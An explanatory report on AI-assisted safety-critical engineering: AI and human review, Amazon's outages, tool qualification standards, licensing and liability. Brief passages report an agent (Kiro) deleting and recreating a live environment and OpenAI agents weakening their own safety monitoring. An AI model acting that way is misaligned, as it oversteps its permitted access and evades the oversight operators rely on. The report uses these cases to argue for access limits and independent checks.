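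In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The figures are rough because a program scored the reviews and could credit a review just for pointing to the right line. Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, compared with the roughly 36% it would have missed if its two reviews had been independent.

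Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to detect some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. An engineer could ask two AI checkers whether a car's stopping distance is more than 40 metres, and ask separately whether it is 40 metres or less. A checker that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. If both checkers do this, they share an error. The method cannot detect a shared error if both checkers answer both questions wrongly, because their answers are then consistent.

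A different kind of check, such as a physical test, will often catch more mistakes than a review by another AI. Suppose a requirement specifies that brake pressure must rise within 100 milliseconds but doesn't specify when the 100 milliseconds start. They were meant to start when the driver presses the pedal. An AI writes code that counts from when the controller receives the signal, and another AI reads the requirement the same way and approves the code. An engineer who measures the delay from pedal to pressure on a real car may find the mistake even without noticing that the requirement is ambiguous.

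### Adding a check or replacing one

An AI check that would be a poor replacement for a team's existing check can still be worth adding to it. Suppose the existing check misses 10% of errors and the AI check misses 30%. If the AI check replaces the existing one, 30% of errors get through. If the team uses both, and the AI check misses half of the errors that the existing check misses, 5% get through.

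Replacing an engineer with a more accurate AI reviewer can let more errors through if the AI tends to miss the same errors as the automatic tests. For example, if the tests miss 10% of errors and the engineer independently misses 10%, 1% get through both. An AI reviewer might miss only 5% of all errors but, because a similar AI wrote the tests, miss 40% of the errors that get past them. With that reviewer in place of the engineer, 4% of errors would get through.

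Before replacing an engineer's check with an AI's, the team needs to know how the AI performs on the errors that get past all the other checks. A parallel trial can measure this. Suppose the engineer catches 59 errors that the tests missed, and the AI catches all 59 too. By the rule of three, the AI probably misses fewer than 5% of errors of this kind. The count leaves out any errors that both missed, and a good team may take years to collect 59. If the errors are dangerous, the team should keep both checks at least until it has collected that many.

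Adding an AI check can also do harm, particularly if the AI can change the work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two AI models review each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code, but its version replaced the original. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it repaired three programs but broke 13, and the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. An AI reviewer should therefore report problems without changing the work. If it does make changes, the new version should go through all the earlier checks again.

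False alarms are another problem. In Song's experiment, about seven in ten of GPT-5.4's findings matched no planted error, though some may have been real faults that nobody planted. An engineer who has to read dozens of these may start to skim. People may also check less carefully if they expect the AI to have caught everything. To guard against this, the team can keep planting a few errors after it adds the AI and count how many its engineers still catch on their own.

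## Human review and senior sign-off

When automatic checks miss an error, a human reviewer may be the last person who can stop it. In March 2026, after a run of outages, Amazon reportedly decided to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies introducing this requirement, but the outages are still a good test of what such a rule could prevent.

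### Amazon's outages

In December 2025 a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Reuters summary published by the radio station WIXX. The Decoder reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

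Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and denies that a second event affected its cloud business. Amazon neither confirms nor denies in its statement that Kiro deleted anything. Both accounts of the December fault can be true, because an agent can delete a live system only if its access settings allow it.

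The retail outages in March did far more damage. On 2 March Amazon's website showed shoppers the wrong delivery times, and the company lost about 120,000 orders as a result. It lost 6.3 million orders in another outage on 5 March. These figures come from internal documents that Business Insider described and NDTV summarised. For six hours during the second outage, shoppers could not check out or see prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

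Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to the incidents. Roytburg reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. NDTV says Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped cause the 2 March outage. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let the engineer's mistake spread too far. That seems to understate the tool's role, since its advice was part of what went wrong, although an engineer who read the wiki herself might have made the same mistake.

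### Whether Amazon adopted the approval rule

The reported rule comes from an email by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's retail systems. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, describes the email and gives the company's reply that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. In its statement, Amazon denies that it "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have misread him, but the published extracts are not enough to tell.

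Commentators have repeated the rule as fact anyway. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* tells business leaders that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews for AI-assisted changes. A team that wants such a rule should justify it on its merits rather than cite Amazon as a precedent.

Amazon does seem to have tightened review in another way. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 critical retail systems. Two people had to review each change, according to NDTV, and engineers also had to document it and pass automated checks. The rules covered changes to these systems whether or not AI had helped write them, so they are consistent with Amazon's denial. Basing review on the affected system is also the better design, because that system determines how much harm an error can do, regardless of who made it.

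### Limiting access and approving changes

A team can limit what an agent can change, or have a person approve each change before it takes effect. Unlike a limit, approval works only if the approver notices the error.

In the December case, Kiro could not have deleted the live environment if its account had lacked permission to do so, whatever led it to start again. An approver would have stopped the deletion only if she had seen it in the plan and understood the consequences. She probably would have, since a deletion is easy to spot. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that engineers could previously get access without it.

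Limits on the agent would not have helped with the outdated wiki, because the engineer made the change. A second engineer might have caught the mistake if she had known the page was out of date, but one who checked the change against the same page would have approved it. Amazon's diagnosis suggests limiting how far any single change can spread, for example by releasing it to a few customers first. The reports about Q suggest this was the outage of 2 March, in which Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. If so, Amazon might have lost only about 1,200 if someone had noticed the problem when the change had reached 1% of shoppers.

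The outage of 5 March followed a change that skipped the formal approval process, according to NDTV. Another approval rule could have been skipped too. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes Business Insider's report that in some failures the requirement for two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed. A release system that rejects any change without a recorded approval would have helped. An approval rule therefore also depends on limiting access, including people's access.

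An AI agent working for a brake controller team should have its own account rather than use an engineer's. It should be able to read most files but change only those its task requires. For example, an agent working on the service reminder could read the library that the reminder shares with the brakes but not edit it. Deleting anything outside its own workspace should require a separate permission that expires after use. The agent should have no control over the software that monitors it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

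Access limits can't show whether a permitted change is correct. An agent assigned to update the brake pressure limit must be able to edit that number, so it can also enter the wrong one. If no test would catch the mistake, the team depends on a reviewer to find it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 agent systems in use and found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

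The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to supervise it, so they get less of the experience they need to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding agents. Developers who seldom need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, yet they have to become fully alert at the moments that matter.

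Reviewers may also have automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence of their own. This habit is understandable when the machine is usually right, because most checks would find no errors and can feel like a waste of time.

Errors also become harder to find as they become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research showing that people monitoring for signals miss more of them as the signals become rarer and the monitoring goes on longer. Reading code is different from watching a screen, but if reviewers behave similarly, a better AI will improve safety by less than its error rate suggests. Suppose an AI makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 changes and the reviewer catches 60% of them, so 20 get through. A new model makes errors in only ten, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, catches 20%, so eight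 get through. The AI's errors have fallen by a factor of five, but those that get through have fallen by only 2.5.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that having a person approve every decision is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. It recommends keeping individual approval for high-stakes decisions, which fits a system of harm grades.

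### How many errors reviewers catch

An AI's mistakes often look like finished work, and Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well people detect them. In their experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's first version was correct for two of the functions. Two others had an error that the automatic checks caught, and the remaining two had a silent error, which the checks missed. The researchers told everyone in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality.

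Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent error got through, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not a good reason for a team to skip another check.

More skilled programmers caught more of the silent errors. Self-described beginners caught 17%, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only seven people were in the advanced group, so 57% is a rough figure, but it suggests that senior sign-off is worth having and that many errors would still get past it. If an intermediate engineer misses 61% and the senior engineer who approves the change misses 43%, about 26% get past both, provided that their misses are independent. They probably aren't, because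 some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Participants caught the silent error 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another.

The experiment may overstate or understate how well reviewers perform at work. A third of the tasks contained a silent error, far more than most engineers would encounter, so participants had more reason to stay alert. But they had no stake in the code and knew less about it than an engineer knows about her own product.

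Warning people about AI errors may not be enough. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT they had manipulated to recommend MD5, an insecure algorithm. They found that neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame participants' over-reliance.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not help them catch the worst errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of code. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the problems it flagged. Reviewers can avoid this by finishing their own review before reading the AI's.

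### How developers oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 developers how they supervise coding agents. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete. They planned the task with it, sometimes writing the crucial code themselves. They could watch it work, but rarely did. They also reviewed the result, which was the kind of oversight they discussed most.

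That review was often less thorough than the word suggests. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- Some developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- Some skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked odd.
- Some trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

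The last habit is the most worrying for safety-critical work because it removes the check where the reviewer is weakest. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although different models often make the same mistakes.

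Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the review shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more than anyone can read. That is reasonable for a prototype. Some of the developers let agents "run wild" on demonstrations but read every line of code that would join a larger system. A team that has time only to skim a brake controller's code should delegate less of it to agents.

Several developers found it harder to review code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as minor as a font size. A senior engineer who signs for a junior colleague's AI-assisted change may find the review even harder, since neither of them wrote it. She could begin by asking the colleague to explain the change without the AI's help, because a change the colleague can't explain isn't ready for her signature.

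### What makes review work

Researchers know more about how review fails than about how to improve it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue in reviewers of AI-written changes as subjects for future experiments. Experiments support some of the usual advice, but some is based only on argument.

The developers in the interviews split work into pieces they could test separately, and said this made review easier. This is some evidence, but nobody measured whether they caught more errors. Smaller changes should also reduce rereading, because developers felt they had to reread everything after each correction in case the agent had altered something else. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines and needs five corrections. If the code arrives as a single change, the reviewer reads 6,000 lines. If it arrives as ten changes of 100 lines, and each correction affects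 only one of them, the reviewer reads 1,500. Someone still has to review how the pieces work together, because two pieces that are each correct can be dangerous in combination.

Explanations of AI-written work clearly influence reviewers, but there is no good evidence that they help reviewers find errors. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) had 111 master's students and 14 professionals choose between pairs of AI-written fixes for security flaws. Participants favoured fixes that were correct and made clear how they removed the flaw. Both fixes in each pair had passed the relevant tests, so the experiment couldn't show whether a good explanation would also lead reviewers to approve a bad fix. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that it might, because people tend to accept detailed, authoritative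 descriptions without checking them.

It makes sense to ask for reasons that a reviewer can check, such as the requirement a change is meant to meet and the cases nobody has tested. The reviewer should give reasons too. If she writes only "Approved", there is little record of what she did, whereas "I sent a negative sensor value and the pressure stayed below 180 bar" records a specific check. A sentence like that is difficult to write for someone who has not looked, though this is only an argument.

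Labelling a change as AI-written is less useful than it sounds, because the label can change a reviewer's verdict on the same code. Iannone and colleagues had participants choose between two fixes, then falsely told them that a person had written one of them. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix.

**Planted errors.** The experiments are good evidence that planted errors can measure how well reviewers detect errors. If a team hides 20 errors among its normal changes and its reviewers catch 12, the measured catch rate is 60%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the reviewers also found six real errors in the same changes, there were probably about ten in total, so about four got through. The real number may be higher, because planted errors tend to be easier to find. Someone outside the review must keep a list of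 the planted errors and confirm before release that all of them have been removed.

The exercise may also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence for this is weaker. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw their results after the first three tasks, and their catch rate for silent errors then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that rise. Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent error. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the drop may be exaggerated. Still, planting a few errors every month is probably better than planting many once a year.

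**Protected time.** People in the same experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because finding and fixing an error takes time. But participants also rated themselves as more thorough than usual on the tasks where they caught the error, and people in the researchers' earlier interviews said they checked less when rushed.

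Requiring senior sign-off on every change could easily use up the time senior engineers have for review. Suppose 20 engineers each submit six AI-assisted changes a day and three senior engineers must approve them all. Each senior engineer would have 40 changes to review a day. At 10.8 minutes each, a figure that was for single short functions, that would take more than seven hours. If only one change in ten affects a high-grade function, and only those need senior approval, the load falls to about 43 minutes a day.

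The review load also depends on which AI the team uses, and accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A team should measure the review load in its trial before promising a schedule.

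Reviewers should have the power to stop a release and should not be responsible for meeting its deadline. The case for this rests on reasoning rather than empirical evidence. A reviewer who can't stop a release only adds a signature, and one who is responsible for the deadline has a reason not to look too hard. A reviewer should be able to reject a change because she doesn't understand it, without having to prove it is wrong. The release system should then block the change until she or another qualified engineer, who has no stake in the deadline, approves a new version.

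A team can find out whether its reviewers use their power to reject changes by counting how often they do. Suppose a trial has shown that an AI gets 5% of its changes wrong, and a senior engineer has approved the last 200 without rejecting or correcting any. At that error rate, about ten should have been wrong, and the chance that all 200 were right is roughly one in 28,000. Either the AI has improved a great deal since the trial or the engineer has stopped finding its errors. The team could find out which by planting a few errors in her next batch.

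## What standards, regulators and professional rules leave to people

Even if a team has measured its AI carefully and trained its reviewers well, a safety standard, regulator or licensing board may require more before the team can use the AI's output. Most of their rules specify what evidence must accompany the AI's work and who must take responsibility for it, and hardly any forbid AI.

### Qualify the tool or verify its output

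Engineers have always had to worry about their tools, since a faulty compiler can put an error into a product even when the source code is correct. Safety standards give the team two options. It can verify everything the tool produces as thoroughly as if a person had written it. Or it can skip some of that verification if it provides evidence that the tool can be trusted for that use, a process called tool qualification.

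EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, applied the same choice to AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. A company may not need to qualify an AI tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's output. If it relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes EASA's approach and is not a finished rule, but existing standards for cars and aircraft work in much the same way.

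### Classifying a tool under ISO 26262

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, assign each use of a tool a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. They judge whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one and, if so, how confident they are that something else in the process would prevent or catch the error. The tool gets level 1, and needs no qualification, if a malfunction could do neither or if the engineers have high confidence in their other steps. Medium confidence gives level 2, and anything lower gives level 3.

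At levels 2 and 3, the product's integrity level determines which evidence counts most. For a level D product such as a brake controller, the standard highly recommends validating the tool against its requirements or using one developed under a safety standard. It gives less weight to a good record on earlier projects, which is the evidence a team can most easily collect about an AI.

Suppose an AI writes the function that keeps brake pressure at or below 180 bar. It could introduce an error by typing 810 instead, so its level depends on how well the rest of the team's process would catch that error. The team can reasonably claim high confidence of catching it, which gives the AI level 1, if an engineer writes tests from the requirement without seeing the code, a static analysis tool examines the code, and technicians measure the pressure on a real car. The claim is much weaker if an engineer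 only reads the code, since reviewers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of silent errors. ISO 26262 doesn't define "high" as a percentage, so whether the team's confidence qualifies is a matter of judgement.

An AI that writes the tests instead may end up at level 3, while the code generator is at level 1, unless engineers compare its tests with the requirement or plant faults to see whether the tests fail. None of its output goes into the car, but a test that accepts 810 bar fails to detect an error, which counts just as much as introducing one.

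Using AI to write both the code and the tests can invalidate the code generator's rating. The team had high confidence in its process partly because a person wrote the tests. An AI writing them might misread the requirement in the same way as the code generator, so much of that confidence would be lost. The team should classify all its AI tools together and reclassify them whenever it drops or automates a check. Cancelling the vehicle test, for example, could raise the code generator's level even though the AI hasn't changed.

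### What aviation asks for, and why AI fits badly

Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. A companion standard, DO-330, describes the qualification itself. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software's letter grade and on what an error in the tool could do:

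| Possible effect of a tool error | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Misses an error, when the team has also used the tool's result to justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI that wrote level A flight software would need qualification to TQL-1 if its output were not fully verified, and that is about as demanding as developing level A software. The tool's developers would have to write detailed requirements for it, trace them to its source code and show that their tests exercise that code thoroughly. But a language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training. Tests could run every line of the program that multiplies those numbers and still show almost nothing about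 whether the model writes correct code.

TQL-5 is much easier, because the user mainly has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so in its intended setting. A team might require an AI to find every possible division by zero in some code, and the AI would fail if it missed one in the trial. The team could instead require it to find only 95% of them, but something else would then have to catch the rest, so the qualification might save little work.

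Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, points out in the presentation *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results are probabilistic, while qualification relies on predictable tools. Charrier asks whether anyone can estimate how many errors and false alarms an AI will produce, and concludes that a person must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

Variation between an AI's runs matters much less when the team verifies the output. If the AI writes a function ten different ways in ten runs, the team can choose one version and verify it, and that version won't change by itself. To rely on the AI without verification, the team would need evidence about every answer it might give, including answers to prompts nobody has tried. Fixed settings can reduce the variation, but the AI can still make the same mistake every time.

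New versions of a model also have to be validated. If validation takes three months and the supplier withdraws the model after six, the team can rely on it for only three months before it has to validate a replacement. A team can avoid this by downloading a model and keeping it, but it then gives up later improvements.

A more promising solution is to leave the AI unqualified and qualify a tool that checks its work. For example, an AI could write a proof that brake pressure never exceeds 180 bar, and a conventional program could confirm each step. The checking program is far simpler than the AI and behaves predictably. The team then needs to trust only the checking program and the specification.

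Standards bodies are working on rules for AI tools. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying these tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for AI planned for publication at the end of 2026. A team can use drafts to prepare, but should ask its regulator or assessor before relying on them.

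### Where the FAA and EASA stand

Aviation regulators have written far more about AI on board aircraft than about AI that helps to design them. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that learn from data, and EASA plans to extend them to generative AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a longer concept paper that also covers other AI techniques and more advanced automation. EASA also has separate work on "trustworthy AI tools", which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* schedules for 2024–2027.

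EASA does not seem hostile to AI in engineering offices. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the finalists for a project award at the agency's September 2026 conference included Xcert AI, an assistant for engineers working through certification requirements. But EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. People need a workable role, with training and the ability to override the system.

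In the United States, the FAA has no rule or advisory circular for assessing aircraft designed with AI, according to the consultancy JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI*. JDA expects the FAA to treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing safety requirements, not as a substitute for engineering judgement. An applicant would therefore still have to show that a wing designed with AI is strong enough. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a general approach that builds on aviation's experience with software and automation. One of its principles is that designers must separate people's responsibilities from the requirements on tools, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. On that principle, a company can require an AI to meet a specification but can't make it responsible for a design decision.

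### AI-drafted nuclear licensing documents

Companies that want to build nuclear reactors have strong reasons to speed up licensing. The American company NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour developing the information for its first design application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That July, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, announced an AI tool that compiles the engineering and safety reports for licence applications, for people to check and refine. Supporters argue that much of this work is assembling analyses that engineers have already done, and that AI can free those engineers for harder problems.

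Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf dispute this in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They argue that licensing is a process for establishing whether a plant is safe, and that treating it as paperwork to speed up undermines it.

The developers' case holds up better for tables and cross-references than for safety arguments, where the critics are more persuasive. An AI can copy a pump's flow rate from an analysis into a report, and a program can confirm that the two numbers match. But the report may also have to explain why a reactor's two backup pumps can't fail together. An engineer writing that explanation may realise that both pumps get their power from the same switchboard. If no existing document mentions the switchboard, an AI might write a convincing explanation that leaves it out. The savings may also be smaller than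 they look, because NuScale spent its money on developing the information as well as writing it up.

The NRC's rules have long applied to an application's contents, no matter who or what wrote them. Applicants must provide information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, and they must sign the application under oath. For designs that matter to safety, the rules have also required individuals or groups other than the original designers to check the design. An AI can draft the documents under these rules, but people must swear to them and check the design. The May 2025 order also directed the NRC to revise its regulations, so applicants should read the current wording.

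Evans reports in *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* that companies already use AI to draft applications to the FAA, and that the agency uses AI to help evaluate them. If similar models do both jobs, they may miss the same hazard. An applicant therefore shouldn't count the regulator's review as an independent check without knowing how the regulator does it.

### Responsible charge

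In the United States and Canada, a licensed professional engineer must seal the plans for many buildings, bridges and water systems. American engineers may seal only work for which they were in "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as active engagement in the engineering from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who do. An engineer who only reviews the finished drawings doesn't meet this definition.

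The definition rules out a common way of using AI, in which an agent produces a complete design overnight and an engineer reads it in the morning. The engineer would need to be involved earlier, for example by setting the constraints, choosing between the agent's options and correcting the work as it develops.

Most US states don't require a license for engineers who work on their employer's products, so many people who design car brakes have no professional engineer's seal. ISO 26262 and the company's procedures determine who approves their work. The idea of responsible charge is still useful to them because it describes what someone should have done before signing.

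### The NSPE's Case 24-2

The NSPE's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. A client had hired "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts had recently retired. Engineer A used one AI tool to draft the report and another, which was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A, to draft the plans.

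Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was satisfied with the report apart from minor edits, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required. Engineer A had not told the client about the AI.

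The board reached three conclusions:

- Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out required technical citations.
- Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans was.
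- Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to disclose the AI, unless the contract required it.

Under the opinion, the depth of the engineer's involvement matters more than the choice of tool. The board compares an AI to an engineering intern, whose work a responsible engineer guides, questions and understands before accepting it. The comparison is helpful but makes the job sound easier than it is, because an engineer learns over several months which mistakes an intern tends to make, while an AI's typical mistakes can change with the next version.

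The opinion is less clear on other points. In its discussion, the board says the AI's contribution was large enough to warrant disclosure under the society's code, but it concludes that the engineer had no obligation to disclose it. The board also treats uploading data to "open-source" AI software as much like publishing it. Open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer without sending the data anywhere, so the board probably had a public online service in mind. A team should therefore check where a tool sends its data, whether or not the tool is open-source.

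### What licensing boards have said since

NSPE opinions are not law, but state and provincial boards can discipline the engineers they license. In November 2024, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concluded that existing rules were adequate. Engineers may use AI, but they should check its output is complete and accurate, and shouldn't use it for projects they aren't already competent to do. The same month, British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has since adopted as a guideline.

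North Carolina has the strictest wording. Under the state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), an engineer must be able to reproduce the AI's output without using any AI program. The engineer should also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions and supervise the work in progress as well as the final product. In ethics training slides, NCDOT (2026) reminds the state's engineers that it is up to them to demonstrate responsible charge.

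Engineers don't redo every calculation by hand when they use ordinary software, so "reproduce" can't sensibly require that for AI. If an AI sizes a beam, the engineer could confirm the size with a conventional program and a rough hand calculation. The rule is harder to satisfy when an AI has searched 50,000 possible layouts for a pipe network. The engineer can verify that the chosen layout works, but may be unable to show independently that it is the best. The guidelines don't explain how to handle such a case, but a cautious engineer would claim only that the layout meets the requirements.

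In 2025, NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, issued a national position statement that calls for independent checks of AI output and urges boards to write their own rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to the state's engineers in January 2026 in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. A proposal in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would define a seal as a statement that the professional is in responsible control of the document. Under that definition, an engineer who sealed an AI's work without being in responsible control of it would be making a false statement.

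PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, went into more detail in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which its board approved in May. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers, see how its output changes when the inputs change, and look for cases in which it fails. PEGNL accepts that nobody can inspect the inner logic of most language models, so it expects more human review and independent verification. Engineers must also record the tool's version, its role and their checks. They must disclose AI that materially affects their work, a duty that goes further than Case 24-2.

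An engineer can't blame software in a disciplinary hearing, and PEGNL warns that ignoring its guidelines could also lead to discipline. RICS, an international professional body for surveyors, has a comparable standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), which took effect on 9 March 2026. RICS members and regulated firms must follow it when they make material use of AI.

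### Who is liable for harm

Licensing boards can suspend an engineer, but they don't decide who pays an injured person. In negligence cases, courts in the United States and Canada generally ask whether the engineer took the care a reasonable engineer would have. PEGNL describes its guidelines as advice on what is normally expected of a "reasonable and prudent" professional. An injured person's lawyer could therefore use them as evidence, but the court would make the decision.

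The law on defective products is stricter because an injured person usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a car's braking software is defective and injures someone, the car's manufacturer is liable whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The directive also covers defects caused by later software updates under the manufacturer's control.

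Several of its provisions affect how a team should work with AI. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't. The presumption also applies if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury. A manufacturer can rebut the presumption in either case, but this will be harder if it doesn't know which model wrote a brake function or who checked it.

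In most EU countries, manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that their own AI and reviewers missed it is not enough. If a routine test would have revealed the 810 bar limit, the defence fails.

A manufacturer may be able to recover some of its costs from the AI's supplier, but this depends largely on their contract, and suppliers' standard terms usually limit what they will pay. The manufacturer can't claim its recall costs under the directive, which compensates only individual people. Someone injured by the brakes might try to sue the AI supplier directly, but no court has yet settled how the directive applies when the AI system is itself a product but isn't part of the car. A company should therefore assume it will bear the cost of the AI's mistakes unless its contract says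 otherwise.

### Reserved tasks and accepted responsibility

For each task, a team should find out whether the rules require a person to do the work or only to take responsibility for it. Under ISO 26262, someone independent of the department that developed a system must review its hazard analysis. An AI can suggest missing hazards before that review, but the reviewer must be a person. People must also carry out the NRC's design checks and make the decisions covered by responsible charge.

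Engineers in Texas may, however, have an AI draft a report that they then review and seal, and a reactor company may have an AI draft its application. DO-178C also allows some automation. It requires independent verification of some work, but its definition of independence lets a tool do the equivalent of a person's check. If nobody verifies the tool's results, the tool must be qualified, which is difficult if the tool is an AI.

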